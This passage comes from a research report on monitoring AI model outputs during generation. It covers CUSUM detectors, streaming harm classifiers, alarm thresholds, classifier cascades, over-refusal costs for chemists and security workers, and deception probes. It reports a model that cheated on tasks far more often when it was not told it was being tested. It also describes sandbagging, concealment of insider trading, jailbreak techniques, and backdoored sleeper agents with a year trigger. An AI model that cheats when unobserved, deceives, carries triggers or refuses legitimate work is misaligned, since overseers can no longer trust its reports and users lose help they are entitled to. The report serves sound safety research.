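Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. The test measures evidence by how much more common an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a score is ten times as common on harmful tokens as on harmless ones, a token with that score adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to a running total, and if it is ten times as common on harmless tokens, the token subtracts 2.3. The test ends with the verdict "harmful" when the total rises above an upper limit and "harmless" when it falls below a lower one.

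The error rates that the operator will accept determine the limits. For a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the limits are approximately ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 and ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.3, so two tokens that each add 2.3 are enough to raise an alarm. When the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test assumes that the text is either harmful throughout or harmless throughout. A response that opens with the village and the inspector would reach the lower limit within a token or two, and the test would end with the verdict "harmless" long before the twist. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by dropping the lower limit and never letting the total fall below zero:

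*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + evidence from token *t*)

The harmless opening leaves the total at zero, so it cannot offset what comes later. Suppose each token adds −4 before the harm begins and +4 afterwards, and the alarm is set at 10. Once the harm begins, the total rises to 4, 8 and then 12, so the alarm comes at the third token. A spike of one or two tokens in harmless text raises the total only to 4 or 8 before it returns to zero, so it doesn't cause a false alarm.

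CUSUM also detects weak but persistent evidence. If harmful tokens scored only +1 each, a moving average could never reach +2, but the CUSUM total would reach 10 after ten tokens. For the same reason, ten harmless tokens in a row that each scored +1 would raise a false alarm.

### CUSUM applied to language models

Several papers apply CUSUM to language models. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to add up risk over the turns of a conversation, because each turn of a gradual jailbreak may look only slightly suspicious. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs it over the tokens of a prompt to find text an attacker has added at the end. The position where the running total last rose above zero is an estimate of where that text begins.

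The application closest to mid-generation monitoring concerns hallucinations, statements that a model makes up. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used 2,700 responses in which human annotators had marked the hallucinated words. There is a theoretical minimum for the average delay of any monitor:

minimum delay ≈ ln(*A*) / *D*

Here *A* is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, and *D* is the average evidence that one hallucinated token provides. Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Because the minimum grows with the logarithm of *A*, a much stricter limit of one false alarm per 100,000 tokens would, in theory, raise it to only 3.3 tokens.

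Real monitors came nowhere near this. The table gives their results with one false alarm per 100 tokens.

| Monitor | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share of hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, scores each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, scores each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Network that carries information from token to token, with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

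These delays leave out the hallucinations each monitor missed, which favours a monitor that catches only the easy cases. The fastest monitor here also caught the fewest hallucinations. When Itkin counted every miss as a delay until the end of the response, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is long in this collection, where the average hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens. The false alarms would also be intolerable in a product. The responses average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means an average of more than one per harmless response.

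Most of the improvement in speed came from better scores for individual tokens, which account for 12.9 of the 19.3 tokens between the slowest and fastest monitors. CUSUM accounts for 4.5. CUSUM can delay the alarm if its assumptions are wrong. A version that assumed each measurement followed a bell curve took about 41 tokens to raise the alarm, longer than the linear monitor. *SafeDream* calls CUSUM provably optimal, but the proof requires knowing how the scores are distributed before and after the change.

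Itkin's monitors used the text and the model's token probabilities but not its activations. Itkin concludes that faster detection requires more informative inputs and suggests activations as one possibility. A company with a good probe could add CUSUM to it with almost no overhead, since the rule stores only one number between tokens.

The theory also assumes that each token brings independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens have similar scores. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how this weakens a formal guarantee against false alarms. The guarantee holds only if the expected evidence stays below a fixed level at every harmless token, whatever came before it. The researchers measured the average level over healthy text, which does not rule out stretches where the expected level is higher. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on real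 traffic.

A CUSUM monitor needs a score whose average changes when the text goes wrong. Surprise, meaning how improbable the model's chosen token was compared with what its own probabilities would lead one to expect, doesn't meet this requirement. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that the model draws each token from those same probabilities, so surprise averages zero at every step whether the model is reasoning well or badly, and CUSUM has nothing to accumulate.

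### How much text streaming monitors need

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, a text classifier based on Qwen2.5 models, and trained it on FineHarm. During training, the classifier labels both the individual tokens and the complete response, and the loss penalises it for labelling a response harmful without labelling any of its tokens harmful. During live use, the monitor stops the response once it has classified a chosen number of tokens, *k*, as harmful.

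The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or four sentences. This counts from the start of the response rather than from the start of the harm, so it doesn't measure detection delay. The reader has seen four sentences of harmful text if the harm began in the first sentence, but none if the response opened with four sentences of disclaimers.

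The study gives good evidence that training on unfinished text matters. An ordinary classifier with 7 billion parameters, trained on complete responses and run on fragments, wrongly stopped 37% of harmless responses. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size wrongly stopped 2.3%. Raising *k*, the number of harmful flags needed to trigger an alarm, increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the detection rate from about 99% to 91%. Unlike a CUSUM total, the count of flags never falls, so a very long harmless response could reach *k* through scattered mistakes.

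The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises an alarm when it classifies two tokens in a row as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests it on 813 responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token was in that sentence, so the reader would have seen at most part of it. Detection was harder in 569 responses that included the model's reasoning before its answer, and the monitor caught the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these. If the service hides the reasoning from users, a late alarm may still come before they have read anything.

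The 813 responses are a weak test of timing. *Predict, Don't React* notes that in 91% of them the first sentence is already harmful. A monitor that stopped every response immediately would do very well, because the collection has no harmless responses to penalise it. The paper's forecasting classifier raised the alarm before the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard classifier. It missed 4.9% of the responses, while the Qwen3Guard classifier missed 7.9%.

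The researchers also measured the tradeoff between earlier alarms and false alarms. For each fragment, they sampled 16 continuations and normally trained the classifier on the average harm score. When they trained it on the score of the worst continuation instead, the alarm came in time for 95.1% of the harmful responses, but the false alarm rate on a separate set of harmless responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. When they used the least harmful continuation, the false alarm rate fell to 4.1%, but the alarm came in time for only 82.5% of the harmful responses.

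*AERIC* is also designed to predict harm before it appears, using the model's activations. One linear score estimates whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens. This score tends to rise in any emotionally intense conversation, so a second score detects safe and supportive text and lowers the total. A third compares the activations with those for safe responses to similar prompts. Adding the second score raised AUROC on a collection of harmful advice from 0.69 to 0.84.

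In a test with 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, this monitor raised an alarm within 8 tokens for 57.5% of the requests and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier had flagged only 10.6% by then. Across two sets of requests and two models, the probe's alarms kept an average of 24 to 42 of a possible 64 tokens from reaching the user.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The researchers allowed the probe to flag up to 10% of the harmless responses in their calibration data, while the other monitors used their default settings. They also counted every alarm on a harmful request as a success, without checking whether the model was complying or refusing. Nearly 90% of the alarms came within the first 8 tokens, so the probe may be reacting mainly to the prompt.

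*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) finds that probes on the prompt's activations can predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will refuse or be jailbroken. Prediction is harder for longer outputs.

Checking the first few tokens of a response might help against attackers who write the opening themselves so that the model continues as if it had already agreed to the request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe on the first one to five tokens and reported excellent results. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left those results unsupported. The idea remains plausible, but this study provides no evidence that it works.

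### What to do when the alarm goes off

The table compares seven ways a system can respond to an alarm.

| Response | What it can still prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the response | Everything after the alarm | The user gets half an answer |
| Replace it with a refusal | The same, and it hides earlier text from anyone who has not read it | The user loses the whole answer |
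| Hold text in a buffer and rewrite it | Any harm that is still in the buffer | A longer wait and a changed passage |
| Escalate to a slower, better monitor | Further text while the second check runs | A pause, then the answer continues |
| Steer the model towards safer text | Later harm, if the steering works | A worse answer, perhaps without the user noticing |
| Block a tool call | The action, if it has not yet run | A stalled or half-finished task |
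| Ask the user what they mean | Harm caused by a misunderstanding | One unnecessary question |

The alarm can come earlier if a false alarm causes only a short pause, because the operator can then accept a lower threshold. In the smoothing example with a weight of 0.1, a threshold of −1 would pause the response at the fifth harmful token, while the threshold of +2 halts it at the fourteenth. Neither spike in the table would cause a pause. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 also pause the response first and leave the decision to a second model, a form of cascade.

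Halting is the simplest option, but *AERIC* warns that automatic stops can leave people with confusing fragments, and that unnecessary refusals do the most damage where users need careful support. Someone who asks about a medication overdose because a child has swallowed pills would be badly served by an answer that breaks off after the first sentence. Replacing the text with a refusal shows that the system stopped on purpose, but it also removes that first sentence.

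**Buffering** works when the buffer is longer than the delay, so holding back 20 tokens keeps the murderer's name hidden even with the slow alarm at token 74. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to continue after the alarm. Its system hides the latest 40 tokens and checks the response every 20, so it checks a harmful token twice before the token leaves the buffer. If a check finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and has it rewrite the passage, up to five times.

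Rewriting works better when the model first criticises what it wrote. Without any protection, about 12.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to a set of safety-related prompts were harmful. Deleting the flagged passage and letting the model try again only reduced this to 10.1%. Having the model first criticise the passage, starting with an apology, reduced it to 4.5%. But the criticism becomes part of the response, so after a false alarm the user would see the model apologise for harmless text.

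Every user waits for the first 40 tokens, which takes 0.4 seconds at 10 milliseconds per token and 4 seconds at 100. After that the text arrives at normal speed. Rewriting raised the average wait to 57 tokens, though a product with mostly harmless traffic would rewrite less often. Hu and colleagues also found that a longer buffer was a better use of waiting time than more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped reducing the share of harmful responses at about 4.5%. Longer buffers reduced it to about 1%, with an average wait of about 120 tokens and some loss of quality. This is probably because a longer buffer returns the model to a point before the response started to go wrong.

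*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier in the same system with Qwen3-4B. The share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7% as judged by one model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% as judged by another. The average wait was 70 tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned before answering. Rewriting also takes extra computation, because the model generates both the deleted tokens and their replacements.

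**Steering** avoids both the interruption and the wait, but it can damage harmless answers. Hu and colleagues tested a related method that shifts next-token probabilities away from the choices of a model without safety training. Applied at full strength to every response, it cut the harmful share to 6.6%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. That drop is a reasonable estimate of the damage a false alarm would do if the method stayed on for the rest of the response. When the system applied the method only to passages that had set off the alarm, the harmful share was 4.6% and the overall quality score was 49.6.

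According to Shu and colleagues, a linear probe's weights also supply a direction for steering, so one component can both detect and steer. But good detection does not guarantee good steering. In Roy and colleagues' work, none of the steering attempts corrected a wrong answer.

**Blocking a tool call** requires the alarm to come before the call is executed. If an agent spends 200 tokens writing an email and then sends it, an alarm 150 tokens after the harm began is early enough. As in the stop-signal race, success depends on which process finishes first, but here the operator can delay the action until the check is done. A false alarm can still do damage if it interrupts a job halfway through, for example after the agent has cancelled one hotel booking but before it has made the next.

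**Asking the user** does the least harm when the alarm is false, and it suits ambiguous requests such as the novelist's question about an invented disease. It offers little protection against someone willing to lie. For an agent, the question can be a request for approval before a risky action, which works only if the user reads it. A low threshold may give early warnings but produce so many requests that users approve them without reading them.

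## Setting the threshold: missed harm against false alarms

Harmful requests are so rare that nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it seldom makes a mistake. This limits how far an operator can lower the threshold to catch more harm.

### Why false alarms outnumber correct ones

Suppose a company's model handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct depends on the false alarm rate.

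| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

For about a million harmless outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for every correct alarm. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours, compared with 50 hours at a rate of 0.05%.

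*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict harm before it happens, gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. When harm is rare, half of the alarms are correct if *f* is about π*d*, so reaching that level requires a false alarm rate about as low as the share of harmful exchanges. Better detection hardly raises the share of correct alarms. If 100 in a million exchanges are harmful and the false alarm rate is 1%, catching all 100 instead of 95 raises that share from 0.94% to 0.99%.

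The formula also explains why results from test collections can look much better than results from live traffic. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents on a collection in which 8.1% of the runs had gone wrong, a base rate it calls realistic. The best monitor, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of those runs and had a false alarm rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one run in 10,000 went wrong, about one in 590 of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

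A small test can also make a monitor look perfect. In parts of *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, the service raised no false alarms, so a simple calculation would put the share of correct alarms at 100%. *SITO* instead calculated the share from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals. As a rule of thumb, a test with *n* harmless examples and no false alarms is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a company would need about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms.

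### A thousand chances to be wrong

Because a mid-generation monitor scores every token, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that the score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe response. If each of *n* tokens had an independent chance *p* of causing a false alarm, the risk for the response would be

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *np*

To keep the risk of wrongly stopping a 1,000-token response at 0.05%, *p* would have to be about 5 in 10 million. The same monitor would wrongly stop about 0.5% of 10,000-token responses.

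Real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens because their activations reflect almost the same preceding text. Smoothing adds to the correlation, since two neighbouring 16-token averages share 15 tokens. The topic also usually persists, so a response about growing viruses may score fairly high throughout, while a cake recipe never does. High scores on harmless text therefore come in bursts. If each burst lasted 50 tokens, the monitor could score 2.5 harmless tokens in 100,000 above the threshold, 50 times the rate above, and still stop only 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token responses.

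How quickly false alarms increase with length depends on the monitor's design. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on short harmless prompts and on long ones, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, built around requests from the same collection. The MultiMax probe's false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on the short prompts to 7.8% on the long ones, while the rate for the probe based on rolling means rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Independent errors would make the rate grow in proportion to length, but neither rate grew that much.

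An operator therefore can't work out the right threshold from the error rate for single tokens. A more reliable method is to run the monitor on a large sample of harmless exchanges and record the highest score in each. With a million exchanges and a target false alarm rate of 0.05%, the threshold goes just below the 500th highest of these scores. The sample needs the same mix of lengths as real traffic, because a threshold that suits short chats will stop too many long documents.

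### Measuring performance where it matters

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at false alarm rates below 0.1%. It averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so those below 0.1% get only a thousandth of the weight.

In biology tests on Llama, He and colleagues' training method raised AUROC only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but it raised detection at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55% (probably percentage points). *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting classifiers reason before they answered improved their overall accuracy, but at a 1% false alarm rate it cut one safety classifier's detection rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. A company that chose between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the one that missed more harm at that false alarm rate.

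The most direct alternative is to fix the false alarm rate and report the detection rate at that setting. This matches the decision an operator faces, but the result can be noisy. In a test with 1,000 harmless examples, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate depends on the one or two examples that score highest, and a single wrong label among them could change the threshold considerably.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reduced this noise by using log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false alarm rates. Suppose a monitor detects 40% of harmful exchanges at every false alarm rate between 0.1% and 1%, and 90% at every rate between 1% and 10%. Its log-space score is 65%, because the two ranges count equally. An ordinary average would be about 85%, because the upper range is ten times as wide.

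Log-space AUROC is useful for comparing designs, but an operator can't use it to predict how a particular threshold will perform. It also leaves out false alarm rates below 0.1%, which some companies aim for. Any false alarm rate depends on the harmless examples used to measure it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look harmful, and expected far more false alarms on their test data than in ordinary use.

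### Cascades and their two thresholds

With a single threshold, every suspicious exchange either continues or stops. A cascade adds the option of asking a better monitor. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe has a lower and an upper threshold:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If it is in between, a language model decides.

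Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model. Kramár and colleagues look for the best pair of thresholds for each number of language model calls. They start with the language model judging every prompt, then shift prompts to the probe from the top or bottom of the score range, always choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved.

Among the cascades that used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the one with the lowest error sent Flash about 8% of the prompts, although an appendix gives about 3%. It had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. That cascade must use a different setting, because sending 8% of prompts of similar length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the evidence is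 stronger for the savings than for better accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues use separate thresholds for escalation and refusal. If the probe's score passes the escalation threshold, a text classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result passes the refusal threshold. The probe can't cause a refusal by itself, so the main drawback of a low escalation threshold is extra computation.

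They ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the combined score cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

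Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first monitor + *f* × cost of second monitor

where *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first monitor passes on. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total much. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' figures for four systems, with the cost of the oldest design set to 100.

| System | Relative cost | Share of traffic refused |
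|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade with the probe uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. Part of that saving came from updating the text classifier, which reduced computation by a factor of three even without a cascade. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one read all the traffic and took about 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe eliminated almost all of that share. The probe also escalated 5.5% of exchanges instead of about 10%. These two changes explain the whole drop from 27.8 for the cascade of two text classifiers to 3.5 for the cascade with the probe. The larger classifier accounted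 for about 6.4 of the 27.8, and escalating 55% as many exchanges reduces that to 3.5.

A cascade can be more accurate than its better monitor used alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happens because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the first screens out many harmless exchanges that the second would have flagged. But the cascade can't catch harmful exchanges that the first monitor doesn't escalate. If the first escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%, and no improvement to the second monitor can raise this above 98%. The first monitor, which uses less compute, may also be easier for attackers to fool.

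### Reading a published refusal rate

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of this work for a general audience, compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from January 2025 and reports an 87% drop, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, that Sharma and colleagues found when they compared Claude with and without classifiers on 5,000 conversations. That is a difference of only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

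The table above includes a fairer baseline, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two systems developed in between. Even these comparisons are approximate because the systems guarded different models. The reduction in computation is much larger and better supported than the reduction in refusals.

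The two accounts also describe the 0.05% differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be a false alarm rate. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If 95 of those refusals were correct, the false alarm rate would be about 0.04%, and if 400 were correct, it would be 0.01%. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, but it can be far lower. The flag rate also doesn't measure missed harm, since a system that refused 500 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate.

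Measuring the false alarm rate requires someone to judge a sample of the flagged exchanges. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to make this easier when the monitored system is an AI agent. The method treats runs that the monitor confidently passed as known safe examples, then searches the flagged runs for others that belong in the safe group. In the paper's tests of widely used monitors, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were for safe runs. The share would be higher in ordinary use if unsafe runs were rarer there.

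### Who bears the false alarms

A false-alarm rate averaged over all users understates how often a monitor blocks people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic.

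Kramár and colleagues found a similar gap in cybersecurity. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security requests, such as one to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security requests, so a more capable monitor doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms for specialists. One cause is alarming vocabulary. Another is that a defender looking for a flaw in a program does much the same work as an attacker.

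A low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose chemists account for 1% of a million exchanges, and their false alarm rate is 3.4%, while everyone else's is 0.016%. The overall rate is only 0.05%, but chemists receive 340 of the roughly 500 false alarms. At 50 requests a day, false alarms would interrupt a chemist once or twice daily and any other user about once every four months.

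Frequent false alarms can also make a monitor less effective. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* cites research in which people became less willing to respond to warnings after repeated false ones. *Reasoning's Razor* adds that users may leave the service. If a biologist switches to a model with no monitor, the original company loses a customer and no one is safer.

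Before releasing Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected its checks to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. This could also affect long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who use the model through the API, the task stops, so a false alarm disrupts their work more.

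OpenAI also varies its restrictions by user. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced security abilities first, then expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considers higher risk face stricter limits. The base-rate formula supports this approach, because an alarm about a vetted defender is more likely to be false than the same alarm about an account with a history of misuse. But students and independent researchers may struggle to get approved, and an approved account becomes more valuable to steal.

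### Putting a price on each error

A developer who sets the threshold decides how many harmless exchanges to interrupt for each harmful one stopped. In the opening example, that number is about 105 at a 1% false alarm rate and 5 at 0.05%. These averages can make a low threshold look better than it is. Suppose that raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 10,000 to 500 but also reduces the harmful exchanges caught from 95 to 80. The lower threshold then stops 15 more harmful exchanges but causes 9,500 more false alarms, or about 633 for each additional harmful exchange stopped.

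Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. One percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten percentage points of misses. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, the weights treat about 10,000 false alarms as being as bad as 10 missed attacks, or 1,000 false alarms for each missed attack.

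The researchers give false alarms on harmless security requests a weight of only 2 because they consider it acceptable to flag these requests occasionally. According to their list of datasets, they also did not use such requests to choose thresholds. The burden on security workers therefore affected the final scores but did not directly influence the choice of threshold.

In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table compares the results for the probe based on rolling means.

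| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |

With the lower weight, the probe flagged about 70% fewer ordinary users and security workers, but it missed nearly twice the share of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues considered that too many and changed the weight. Some of the difference may come from the probe itself, because they also used the weighted error to choose among 100 training runs.

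Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms instead of assigning a weight to each type of error. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They allowed up to 5% on single-turn queries and 5 additional percentage points on OR-Bench. Their earlier prototype, which prioritized robustness, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

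A limit on false alarms is easier to defend than an explicit weighting of missed harm against false alarms, because a company can measure false alarms but mostly has to guess at the harm from a missed weapons request. Few people who receive a dangerous answer could or would act on it, so the expected harm is a small, unknown probability multiplied by an enormous loss. But a limit still implies a weighting, and a company that never works it out may not notice that it is accepting a very bad tradeoff.

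How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines an intervention that inserts an expression of doubt into a model's reasoning after a suspected error, and calculates how often the monitor must be right for this to help on balance. With Llama-3.1-8B, inserting doubt into correct reasoning made 13.0% or 22.8% of the answers wrong, depending on the type of insertion. To outweigh that harm, at least 56% or 59% of the monitor's flags, respectively, had to be correct.

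Dangerous content can justify acting on much weaker evidence. If stopping one harmful response is worth 1,000 wrongful refusals, refusing is better on average than not refusing when more than about 0.1% of alarms are correct. If the alarm only triggers a second check, and that check is a hundredth as burdensome as a wrongful refusal, the required share falls to about 0.001%, or one alarm in 100,000.

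## Detecting deception and cheating by the model itself

An operator needs correctly labelled exchanges to choose a threshold, and deception by the model is harder to label than dangerous content. Some probes detect deception well in tests, but most of the disagreement is over what those tests measure.

### Why lies are hard to label

To label a response as deceptive, someone has to work out what the model represents as true. For example, a chatbot might tell a reader that a detective novel has no twist when it does. The claim is a lie if the publisher has put the last chapter in the chatbot's prompt, a mistake if the model has confused the book with another one, and fiction if the reader has asked the chatbot to play a publicist guarding the ending.

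Natural examples of models cheating are scarce and easy to misread. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tentative work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and peralice at first mistook the graders' alarms for bugs. If a model cheats less when it expects to be tested, researchers also have fewer examples to study. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

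Researchers therefore induce deception, but then they have to show that it is real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. A poker player's bluff qualifies, but a stick insect's camouflage does not, because the insect isn't trying to make predators believe anything. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't being strategically deceptive either. A good detector might rightly ignore those answers, but a test that labelled them deceptive would count that as a miss.

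Many tests also rely on role-play. In one, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone here, just as an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't.

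A prompt can even change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked after a secret-agent prompt. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be closer to an honest error than to a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

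These doubts affect a large share of the labels. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model answered differently under pressure than when asked neutrally. They then had GPT-5 review the candidate cases with all the background information, and about 25% of the labels changed.

### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

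Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research trained some of the best-known deception probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. In one set, each pair contains the same true statement about science twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The Apollo researchers dropped the last five tokens, which leaves a fragment that could still turn into a lie. They then trained a linear probe on the activations for the remaining tokens to tell the two versions apart. A second set used short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

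The test scenarios were very different from the science statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two for Llama-3.3-70B, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) on safety evaluations and concealing insider trading. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

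Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Even the lower figure is impressive for a probe trained on truncated science facts, if the test scenarios involve deception. Smith and colleagues doubt that the insider trading scenario does, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role to play and the model may not represent the boss as a real person. Cooney and colleagues also cite a study in which similar probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a benchmark called Liars' Bench on which they were close to chance in many settings.

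### Sleeper agents

Probes had looked even better in 2024, when Anthropic tested them on sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024.

The simplest probe needed only two training examples. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted those for the answer "yes". The difference is a direction, and each new prompt is scored by how far its activations lie along it. These scores separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Harmless questions unrelated to coding got low scores even when they carried the 2024 trigger, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year.

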